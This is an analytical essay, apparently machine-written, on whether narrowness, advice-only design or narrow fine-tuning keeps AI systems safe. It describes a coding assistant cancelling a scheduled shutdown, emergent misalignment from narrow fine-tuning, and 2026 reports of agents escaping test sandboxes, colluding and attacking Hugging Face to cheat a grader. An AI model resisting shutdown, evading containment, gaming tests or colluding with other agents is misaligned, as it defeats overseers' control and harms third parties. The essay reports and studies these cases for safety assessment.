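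Finally, a chess engine can only make legal moves. REINS doubts that a fully general search space could exist in a manageable form, because it would have to be infinite in so many dimensions. Text avoids much of this difficulty in practice. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different sequences of 20 tokens, and it doesn't have to search through them all because it builds a sequence one token at a time. The model's makers define this space, just as a chess engine's makers define theirs, but it contains nearly every short command that a computer accepts, including commands that cancel a shutdown.

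Suppose a programmer asks the coding assistant to keep working until all the tests pass, and an administrator has scheduled the computer to turn off at midnight. The assistant reads the schedule, predicts that the work will be unfinished, and runs a command that cancels the shutdown. All of these steps are within the assistant's scope. If the administrator withdraws the assistant's permission to change the schedule, the command will fail, though the assistant may still be able to describe the problem.

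The assistant may also leave the schedule alone even when it has permission to change it. Its developer may have trained it to accept interruptions, in which case its choice doesn't depend only on passing the tests, whereas the choices of Omohundro's robot depend only on winning. Experiments are needed to find out how general-purpose models behave when they have a narrow task.

### Whether a wider search space begs the question

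REINS agrees that we could expect an algorithm to find the tactics Omohundro describes if its search space includes tactics that aren't part of chess. But the paper argues that bringing in such an algorithm assumes what Omohundro has to prove. It compares this to teaching chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants, after which nobody should be surprised if the drone kills its opponent.

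This complaint is fair against anyone who claims that every program with a simple goal is dangerous, because they can't prove that by starting with a program that already has dangerous abilities. It doesn't apply to an assessor examining a product that companies sell. The assessor can check whether a coding assistant can run commands by reading its list of permissions. Stein's estimates of agents' tool use also suggest that wide action spaces are becoming more common.

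Once such products exist, the REINS concession matters more than the accusation of circularity. The post gives good reasons to dismiss the shutdown story for a chess engine, but none for a coding assistant with broad permissions.

The concession may even go too far. A wide search space makes a tactic available to a system, but the system may not use it. The drone is a poor comparison because its makers built it to kill people, whereas the developer of a coding assistant usually tries to train it not to cause harm. An assessor would need evidence about how well that training works.

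### From "could" to "will"

Omohundro's 2016 sentence is about what a system *should* do to achieve its goal. His 2008 paper makes a stronger claim about what such systems *will* do. Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) objects to categorical predictions of this kind. Loosemore accepts for the sake of argument that the systems would be general and very powerful, so his objection doesn't depend on the systems having a narrow scope.

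He argues that the predictions assume a particular design, in which a system reasons with explicit logical statements, stores its goals in the same form, and maximises expected utility. Nobody had built a general system of that kind, so nobody could say how one would inevitably behave. He contrasts it with a design in which very many small elements adjust to one another to satisfy many weak constraints at once. Such a system would take much more of the context into account and wouldn't depend on a single statement of its goal. He counts the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples of this second design.

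This part of the criticism has held up fairly well. Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, and their developers don't write a utility function into them. An assessor therefore can't assume that a coding assistant maximises one fixed quantity, as Omohundro's robot does. But Loosemore's human examples don't support the conclusion that a design without a utility function is safe. People usually resist attempts to kill them, and some have robbed banks. Omohundro says that his reasoning also covers biological minds, companies and committees.

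Loosemore's other argument is weaker. He imagines engineers telling a superintelligent machine that its plan results from a design error, and the disaster happens only if the machine doesn't care. But an intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can fail, and Loosemore thinks it can't coherently know this while treating its conclusions as beyond question. He predicts that it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

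The chess robot doesn't have to contradict itself in this way. It used probabilities when it decided to bolt the door, and it could reach the same decision after adding some doubt about its own reasoning. It could also agree that its designers made a mistake and carry on, because its utility function counts chess wins, not what they intended. Loosemore ends by claiming that even the worst-designed machine of this type will never behave as the stories predict, which is as categorical as the statements he criticises.

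Benson-Tilsen and Soares are more sympathetic to Omohundro, but their paper *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* still describes the early arguments as "primarily philosophical". Omohundro welcomed their formal model as a start on the rigorous science he thinks the problem needs. His argument is a good reason to investigate a system that has the necessary actions and representations, but it doesn't establish how likely that system is to resist shutdown.

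### Toasters, specialised tools and kitchens

Public arguments about AI risk often depend on comparisons with narrow machines. In one of the best-known examples, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 essay that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive, and that it "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will" (Fortune, 2023).

The argument from scope works easily for a toaster. A toaster can't plot against its owner because it can only heat bread and release it, and it represents nothing except perhaps a time or a temperature. Whether it is alive makes no difference, since a chess engine isn't alive either and still reliably finds moves that defeat people. Omohundro's calculation requires a machine that selects actions by their predicted results, but that machine need not be alive. To extend the toaster comparison to a coding assistant,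 Andreessen would have to show that the assistant also lacks the relevant actions or representations.

Fortune also reports his view that AI is a "technical development" that responds to prompts. This describes a simple chatbot reasonably well, but a coding assistant can carry out a long series of commands after a single prompt, so it does much more between human decisions.

Wladawsky-Berger (2023), discussing the essay on his blog, adds that an AI is no more likely to decide to kill you than your toaster is to decide to burn your house down. But toasters do start fires without deciding to, and a coding assistant could similarly delete a hospital's records because it misread a folder name, even if Andreessen is right that it wants nothing.

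Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, makes a better argument in a *New York Times* essay. He mentions studies in which generative AI systems deceived their operators or attempted blackmail. He says specialised systems such as AlphaFold and Waymo's driving software won't misbehave in that way, because "their operating parameters are much narrower" (quoted in Goforth, 2025, *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*).

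An assessor can test this claim by checking what a system is built to do. AlphaFold outputs molecular structures, so it can't write a threatening letter. Waymo's software controls a car and isn't built to negotiate with anyone. Marcus is right about deception and blackmail, but his reason doesn't rule out every kind of harm. A self-driving car can still hit a pedestrian, and someone could misuse a narrow model that designs molecules. His reason also applies only if the model itself is specialised, not if a general-purpose model is marketed for a specialised use.

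Marcus treats narrowness as a protection that general-purpose systems lack, whereas Andreessen uses a narrow machine to reassure people about AI as a whole. In extracts from *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* on his own site, Marcus urges the industry to focus on narrow tools built for particular problems. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view that "you can't really align" large language models, meaning that developers can't reliably make them behave as intended.

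Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, bases his scepticism on what current models fail to understand. Realtid's *Oxfordprofessorn*, a Swedish news report, says that he dismisses the idea of robots taking over the world and likes to point out that the models can't find the kitchen in an unfamiliar house. In a public lecture on the subject in February 2026, he described current systems as disembodied and lacking awareness of time or the state of the world, according to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026).

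These are claims about missing representations, and the argument from scope depends on such claims. They are largely true of a model by itself, since training doesn't give it a clock or a view of the room, but less true of a system with tools. A coding assistant can run one command to get the date and another to list the programs on its computer. Finding a kitchen would matter if the scenario involved household robots, but an attack on the electricity supply in midwinter could take place entirely over computer networks.

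Wooldridge also stresses how unreliable the models are. The abstract of his lecture, Royal Society's *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026), describes them as inconsistent, easily led and unaware of the limits of their own abilities. Faults like these could ruin a long plan, but they could also cause an accident, and Wooldridge expects a major one. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) gives his examples of what could happen as companies rush products to market: a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles, or an AI-driven breach of airline systems. He can therefore doubt a robot takeover and still be seriously concerned about other disasters.

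### Questions for a particular system

An assessor can find out whether the argument from scope applies to a system by asking:

1. Which step of the scenario is supposed to be outside the system's scope? "It only writes code" doesn't identify one, but "it can't send anything to the utility's network" does.
2. Can any output of the installed system carry out that step, including a command or a message to another program? If so, the argument can't rule out an accident.
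3. Can the system represent the effect of the step, using its training, the files it reads or its tools? If the scenario involves resisting shutdown, can it also represent the computer it runs on? If it can't, it could cause the effect only by accident.
4. Did its designers define its goal over a fixed set of states, such as board positions, or do users state the goal in ordinary language? A goal in ordinary language may allow methods that nobody intended.
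5. Could a person or another program complete the step by acting on the system's output? If so, the assessor has to examine the two together.

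## Testing the claim that a system which only advises is safe

A coding assistant that suggests commands for a programmer to run seems safer than one that runs them itself. According to the argument from function, a system is safe because its makers built it as a tool, for instance to calculate or advise. Unlike the argument from scope, this argument doesn't depend on the system being narrow. On this view, an adviser could know everything about power stations and still be harmless, because a person decides what to do with its answers.

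### Karnofsky's Google Maps argument

The best-known version of this claim comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. One of his criticisms in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) was that the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to make very advanced AI safe, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints this criticism.

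Karnofsky's model of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, and he thought an AGI could work the same way. He argued that practically all software could already run as a tool, so this should be the default picture of AGI. He also pointed out that Omohundro, who argued that a chess robot would resist being unplugged, had defined AI as a system that pursues goals by acting in the world, which leaves out a system that only displays its conclusions.

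A year earlier Karnofsky had written out the program he had in mind. It appears in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute's work. In plain words, its lines do the following:

1. Read the user's request and turn it into a utility function.
2. Take the next action from a fixed list of all possible actions.
3. Predict the outcome of that action from a fixed set of data.
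4. Score the predicted outcome with the utility function.
5. If the score is the highest so far, store the action and its score.
6. When the list runs out, report the stored action to the user.

If *A* is the list of actions, *D* the data, *f* the prediction function and *U* the utility function, the program finds

*a*\* = argmax U(f(*a*, *D*)), over all *a* in *A*

and then displays *a*\*. For a route planner with three possible routes of 34, 29 and 41 minutes, the utility is the journey time with a minus sign, so the program reports the 29-minute route. For the general version, the request could be to cure a disease. The report would then break the plan into parts and show what the program expects to happen at each stage. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function would have to do anything beyond the abilities of existing people and computers.

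In his account, an agent runs the same calculation but ends by executing the best action instead of summarising it. As long as programmers can separate the calculation from that last instruction, they can choose which kind of system to build. He found it intuitive that intelligence always involves scoring options before acting on one, though he said he wasn't highly confident of this.

One objection was that a good adviser would have to gather data, which is itself an action. Karnofsky answered that the program treats its data as fixed. If more data would help, it can recommend collecting some, and people can let it take particular steps without review once those steps have proved reliable.

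### How little separates advice from action

Tallinn objected that a tool could too easily be turned into an agent. Someone could write a trivial "master" program that keeps querying the predictor for the best action and then takes it. In his example, the program repeatedly queries the predictor for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would "probably though not definitely" turn the tool into an agent. He noted that a program that could only send data wouldn't necessarily achieve as much as a well-funded person, but he thought the arguments that it would find a way to overpower people were probably correct.

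The tool might even recommend the change. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post, imagines a tool looking for the most efficient way to use everything its owner has. The AI itself may be the owner's most effective resource, so the best plan could be to let it act. The tool could recommend this without deception, simply by answering the owner's question correctly.

Karnofsky was more worried about the user. He called his general version of Google Maps enormously dangerous because it would help its owner get whatever they wanted, including weapons. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning owner who accepted checks from other people. Tallinn thought the risk from bugs and malice was too high to call it safe at all.

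At best, the argument from function rules out a scenario in which the system itself starts the harm. An intruder could still cause a midwinter power cut by asking an advice-only coding assistant how to get into a utility's network and following its instructions, even if the assistant never runs a command.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in 2012. He accepted that an adviser might be the best design, but thought the idea sounded safe mainly because Karnofsky had described it in English. He argued that each line of the program involved a hard problem that the description left out, and that solving these problems would take much the same expertise as making an agent safe.

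He began with the loop over all possible actions, which no real planner can run. Even a route planner approximates, and may use a method that only guarantees a route at most 20% slower than the best. If the best route takes 30 minutes, the planner could return any route that takes up to 36. Which one the driver gets depends on the method as well as the goal. This hardly matters for driving routes, but two plans for curing a disease could score about the same and have very different side effects.

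Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how far a planner can be from the best answer even in a small, exactly defined problem. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. There was still no practical way to compute the shortest solution for every position. People made this progress by studying the puzzle's structure and writing new programs to exploit it. A general planner that did better than people would also need to do original computer science, so Karnofsky couldn't assume that it would just run a human-like prediction method on faster hardware.

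Explaining plans creates another difficulty, because a planner needs a model of its reader to explain them well. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a reader, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and near, having predicted that the patient will respond with suicide, which would eliminate the disease at no cost. The program gives this answer without malice, having scored the effects of its own report along with those of the treatment.

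Changing the score replaces one problem with another. If the program maximises how good the outcome is, it may tell the patient something false that leads to a good result. If it maximises how happy the patient is, it may try to persuade the patient to take drugs. Yudkowsky claimed only that designers would have to rule out these failures in the mathematics, not that any one of them was certain.

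People may also be unable to check the plan. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could justify a move only with a search tree of billions of positions. If an adviser recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted. Designers could require plans that people understand, but the program would then choose plans partly for their effect on the reader, which is how the patient was harmed.

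Finally, Yudkowsky disputed the claim that software normally advises people rather than acting itself. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without first getting the user's approval. Factory robots move parts themselves, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Programs that wait for our decisions seem typical because they are the ones we see.

### Which tools the reply covers

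Yudkowsky's reply concerns a planner that is more capable than people across many fields, which most tools are not. The route planner can't frighten a driver into staying at home, because it has no model of drivers' fears and its only output is a list of roads. His point about checking does apply to some narrow tools. A chemist can't tell from a drawing whether a proposed molecule is toxic, but can test a small amount before making more.

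The discussion post *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* objects that the program in the disease example is still designed as an agent. A real tool would choose the best treatment in one step and the clearest way to present it in another, so it would never choose a presentation for its effect on the disease.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives a more exact version of this answer. Suppose a system recommends a heating plan that would save a household £100 a year. An honest description persuades 40% of households. A description that leaves out the cold bedrooms persuades 90%. A developer could train the system to maximise the expected result,

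P(accept) × V

where V is the value of the plan if the household adopts it. The honest description then scores £40 and the misleading one £90, so training favours manipulation. If the developer scores only V, the value given acceptance, both descriptions score £100 and the system gains nothing by manipulating anyone.

This removes the incentive to mislead but doesn't create one to be accurate. The two descriptions score equally, so the developer still has to reward accuracy separately, and V has to include the cold bedrooms. Drexler also warned that competition could favour manipulative systems. If developers succeed by attracting users, the most appealing advice will often prevail over the most useful.

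That warning applies to today's general-purpose models because developers train them partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. A coding assistant trained this way might tell a programmer that a repair is complete when it has only hidden the error message. An assessor can test for this by giving it programs with known faults and checking whether its reports match what it did. The same test on the route planner would show only whether its times are accurate.

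This kind of detail matters more than whether a system is called a tool or an agent. One commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* argued in mathematical terms that a badly specified system fails in much the same way whichever its designer calls it. The commenter did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer.

### Why people turn tools into agents

Even if a system is safe while it only advises, its owner may later let it act on its own. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition pushes people to remove the human from the process. Despite the title, this pressure comes from users and markets rather than from the AIs.

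The economic part of the case rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only one part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for half of the time a trading system takes to decide, no improvement in the software can make decisions more than twice as fast. The speedup from removing the person grows as the software improves. Suppose a coding assistant takes ten minutes to write a change and a programmer takes ten minutes to review it. Dropping the review would halve the total time. If a new model writes the change in one minute, dropping the review would cut the total from eleven minutes to one.

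The person taking a system's advice may also stop contributing anything of their own. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they picked among moves that several programs suggested. Gwern reports that by around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who rely on a system in this way lose the skill to correct it, like drivers who follow a satnav.

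A systems administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described the same progression in ordinary work. The administrator writes a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. Learning to do this without causing damage took long experience and many errors, and there were still surprises.

Gwern's other argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, when to spend longer on a problem and what to look up will learn more than one that can't. An agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This is less worrying than it sounds, because a model can take many of the actions Gwern lists and still only answer questions. Those actions, such as concentrating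 on one part of an image, happen inside a computation and give the system no power over anything outside it.

The economic argument is stronger, but people can resist the pressure it describes. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change. Chess games also produce a clear result within hours, so players soon found out when their own choices were hurting their results. A utility that let an assistant change its network settings without review might not discover a mistake until the coldest night of the year.

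Advice can also have effects that no single user approved. Gwern notes that route planners change the traffic they predict because so many drivers follow them. In a standard textbook example, 4,000 drivers cross a city by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes *n*/100 minutes when *n* drivers use it. If the drivers split evenly, each trip takes 45 + 20 = 65 minutes. A planner then finds a shortcut, which takes almost no time, that lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. It's the fastest option for every individual, so everyone takes it, and each trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Going back to a wide road would take a driver 85 minutes, so no one does. The delay is a nuisance rather than a catastrophe, but no driver approved it, since each approved only their own route.

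### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler argued that broad ability doesn't have to come from a single agent. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do a bounded task, and some of those systems develop new services when someone needs one. Together they could do everything expected of an AGI, but none would have goals for the world at large.

His example is engineering design. One component talks to the customer, another turns the customer's wishes into a technical specification, and others generate designs and test them in simulation. People then choose what to build. Each component has a task that ends, and developers would tend to remove any work outside that task because it would make the component less efficient. A component may still need very broad knowledge. For example, a translation system can draw on history, chemistry and psychology to translate well,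 even though it only turns one text into another.

Drexler concluded that AGI agents offer "no compelling value", since services would provide the same abilities in a form that developers can test piece by piece. Gwern's trading example doesn't refute Drexler, who expected people to hand over fast, tactical decisions. He thought they would keep the strategic ones, where speed matters less and the stakes are higher. People could still use a system's advice on those, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

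Gwern and Drexler disagree most about the value of human review. Gwern sees it mainly as a delay, while Drexler sees it as part of the product, because a design is good only if it is what people want. Each is right about some kinds of work. A customer's opinion of a new kitchen improves the kitchen, but nobody wants to approve each adjustment of a car's brakes.

Drexler acknowledged that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, which makes his proposal hard to use as a test. An assessor can check whether each component has a bounded task, but also has to check the assembled system, because a planner, a code writer and a program that runs code may form an agent when someone connects them.

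### What companies built

Karnofsky was partly right about the order of events, because the first widely used general-purpose models were advisers. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, answered questions in a chat window and left people to act on the answers.

But these models, unlike his program, contain no list of actions with a score beside each, so nobody can read off which options a model compared and why it chose one. He had expected people to understand general intelligence well enough to write it down, because he thought a system could hardly learn it by trial and error without a perfect simulation of the world. Developers instead trained models to predict enormous amounts of text, without first understanding how the resulting abilities work. The models therefore lack much of the transparency that was supposed to make the tool safe.

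The Singularity Institute's picture of a system driven by one explicit utility function doesn't fit these models either. Yudkowsky's narrower points have held up better, because the models represent a great deal about the people who read their answers, and people often can't fully check a long answer.

Developers make agents with something close to Tallinn's master program. A short program sends the model a task, runs any command in its reply, sends back the result, and repeats this until the model indicates that it has finished. The model outputs only text, and whether that text is a suggestion or an action depends on the program around it. Within weeks of OpenAI offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run on its own. Companies later built such loops into their products. Stein's estimates of agents' tool use show the extent of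 this practice by early 2026.

Gwern therefore predicted the direction better than Karnofsky did. Drexler's prediction is harder to score. Companies do sell AI as services and assemble products from components, but many of those services often use the same general-purpose model, whereas Drexler emphasised components specialised for their tasks.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, goes further than Gwern. It claims that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, even if their engineers want docile tools. Its evidence includes OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. o1 found a way to do its task that its testers hadn't planned, but this is weak evidence about systems that only advise, because the testers had given o1 both a goal and the ability to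 run commands.

### Keeping generality but removing something else

Some researchers have proposed deliberately returning to systems that only advise. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track uncertainty, so the system would answer with a probability rather than a confident statement chosen to please the user.

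Bengio and Cohen's group suggest using the Scientist AI to help researchers and to supervise agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the estimate was too high. For example, if the limit was one in a million and the estimate for restarting a utility's control computer was one in ten thousand, the rule would block the restart.

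This design answers part of Yudkowsky's criticism, because a system trained to give accurate probabilities has no utility function over the patient's health and gains nothing by driving the patient to despair. But training for accuracy can create an incentive to influence events. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* worried that a predictor could make its predictions come true. If it announces that a bank will fail, for example, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The designers would have to train it to predict without considering the effects of its answer.

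Tallinn's objection also remains. Anyone with free access to the Scientist AI could write a loop that queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then takes that action. Protection would have to come from controlling who can query the system and what they can connect to it.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI systems are most dangerous when they combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He recommends building systems that lack at least one of the three and applying stricter rules as a system becomes strong in more of these traits.

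When the coding assistant runs on a capable model, it has generality and intelligence, so whether it falls in Aguirre's most dangerous region depends on its autonomy, which a user may be able to change with one setting. Generality is much harder to add, because no setting will make the route planner write code. An assessor should therefore give more credit for a missing property that would take a new model to supply than for one that a customer can switch on. Aguirre's scheme barely covers harm from a person who uses a powerful adviser, which was Karnofsky's main worry in 2011.

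### The case for AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the strongest recent case that people can keep even general AI under control as a tool. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI systems to act, not just give advice, and argue that people can limit what those systems are able to affect.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. A more capable model doesn't automatically gain power, because people and institutions decide what to connect it to. The paper also predicts that those decisions will take time. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them, and high-stakes uses of AI face similar delays as well as safety rules.

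This gives them an answer to stories about machines that follow an order too literally. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paper clips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. A system with that fault would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. For deployed systems, they recommend familiar engineering controls, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each program only the permissions it needs.

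One reply is that good behaviour in small jobs may not carry over to large ones. The robot's fault is easy to find because it shows at once. A model that can tell a test from real use might pass every test and still act differently in real use. An adviser might give sound advice for years before it is asked a question where its errors matter.

Not every decision goes through a slow institution. Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected in 2025 that individuals adopt AI at work without waiting for their employers to reorganise. A power company may take years to approve an AI system for its control room, but one of its programmers can give a coding assistant full access to a laptop the same day. If that laptop can reach the control room, the slow approval process doesn't protect the company.

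In a joint article in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with members of the same group that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems arrived, and that a strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure. Their remaining dispute is thus largely about how soon much stronger systems will come and whether controls will hold until then, and less about whether a tool is inherently safe.

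Gwern's evidence about human reviewers is relevant to whether the controls will work. If a utility requires an engineer to approve every command from its coding assistant, the rule protects the network only if the engineer reads the commands. The utility can test this by cutting the connection to the real network, slipping a few harmful commands into the queue, and counting how many the engineer rejects.

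## Checking whether a narrow assignment confines a general-purpose system

The utility could try to reduce what a reviewer has to catch by confining its coding assistant to software work. It could instruct the assistant to do nothing else, train it further on that work, or limit what it can access. If any of these methods made the assistant as narrow as the route planner, the argument from scope would apply, because the assistant would lack actions or knowledge that the scenario requires.

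### Losing an ability and declining to use it

A model that declines a task hasn't lost the ability to do it, and a differently worded request may bring that ability out.

An instruction such as "help only with software" is text that the vendor puts before every request. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so whatever the model learned about power stations remains. Limited permissions don't change the model either. Of the three measures, only they are designed to make some actions unavailable to the system, though an administrator can often restore access.

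Further training is harder to classify because it alters the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues argued from the way these models work that a fine-tuned model remains general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from eight open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) fine-tuned on thirteen narrow data sets. Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers tested each model on science questions, school mathematics and following instructions. Averaged over the data sets, six of the eight models scored within 1.7 percentage points of their original score. The other two lost 5.9 and 6.7 points.

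General ability therefore mostly survived, at least under light training, though heavier training might destroy more of it. Each model went through its data once, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The share of coherent answers did fall, by 26.5 percentage points in the worst case, so fine-tuning can make a model less coherent without making it narrow.

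### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside its intended task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. According to Domingues and colleagues, the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence to make quick money, and advocated the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley's group found it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

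The group also ran a control, which *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats as defining the phenomenon. They fine-tuned on nearly identical vulnerable code, but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The faults in the code can't explain the effect by themselves, since the code barely changed while the apparent reason for writing it did.

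Measuring the size of the effect has turned out to be difficult. Most studies put between eight and about fifty open-ended questions to the model and have another language model judge the answers. Domingues and colleagues instead used 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice got no credit for giving more of it. If *r* is the share of answers that show a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ is the share afterwards, their score is

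Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A model that went from 10% to 55% would score 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer now shows the behaviour. These are the averages over all the data sets:

| Model | Misalignment shift Δ | Change in general ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
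| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

For twelve of the data sets, the researchers also trained a control version of each model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly shifted, so the bad answers caused the change, rather than fine-tuning itself.

The effect varies widely between models, with no clear relation to size in the table. Ministral's score may be high partly because the model lost ability, since a model that knows less also gives more wrong answers. Qwen3.8-27B may have been less affected only because the training method reached fewer of its internal parts.

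Insecure code had a much weaker effect here than in the original experiment. Averaged over the eight models, it produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that Betley's group used, although discrimination still shifted by 0.18 on the larger test. The famous answers about electrocution are therefore a poor guide to what a typical fine-tuned model will do. An assessor who asked only those eight questions would have missed the shift in discrimination. The figures have limits because the researchers trained each combination of model and data set only once and used language models as judges.

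According to the persona paper, which offers one of several competing explanations, the model already contains a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a kind of character, and bad examples strengthen it. The researchers found the same pattern behind four unrelated training subjects. When they blocked it throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. When they added it to a model that had not been fine-tuned, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the supposed cause and saw the misalignment rate change as a result.

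*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result: a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how well it would answer them afterward. If these accounts are right, emergent misalignment is partly a consequence of generality. A model that has learned the behavior of many kinds of people from human writing can shift from behaving like one kind to behaving like another, whereas the route planner has not learned how people behave.

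Other researchers attribute the effect to the intent that the examples imply, or to the training process itself. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* criticises the existing explanations for relying on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It also mentions research concluding that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. That would be a problem for a vendor who expects further training to affect only the intended job.

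These experiments mostly measure what models write, so they can't establish what an agent with tools would do. They are still a reason for an assessor to repeat the off-topic tests after every round of fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues note that some remedies only hide the problem, so the model passes standard tests but still misbehaves when something in the context triggers it. The tests should therefore include prompts that resemble the training examples.

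### Agents that left their assigned test

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran another cyber test 122 times that month. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the internet against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester disclosed similar behaviour on the same day as AISI.

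METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sent investigators to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research to study the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that each agent was told to attack a target program through one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this limit at length and put a great deal of effort into getting round it. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

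The agents that joined the attack also recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat on the test and because they were inclined to help other agents. Some agents refused, including one that wrote in its reasoning that the others were "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part.

The attack could not have improved any agent's score. The agents already knew how to produce the answers, but they mistakenly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found them, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version made no such check.

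OpenAI had restricted the agents' permissions as well as giving them instructions. It blocked internet access for many of these tasks but let agents install software through an internal service. The agents first used the service to leave messages for one another, which their existing permissions allowed. Later they exploited faults in the service to reach the internet. An assessor who lists a permission as "can install software" describes its intended use but omits other uses like these.

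In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI still recommends limiting permissions, but warns against relying on any single control. If two controls each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 attempts, but the second control adds no protection against a flaw that defeats both.

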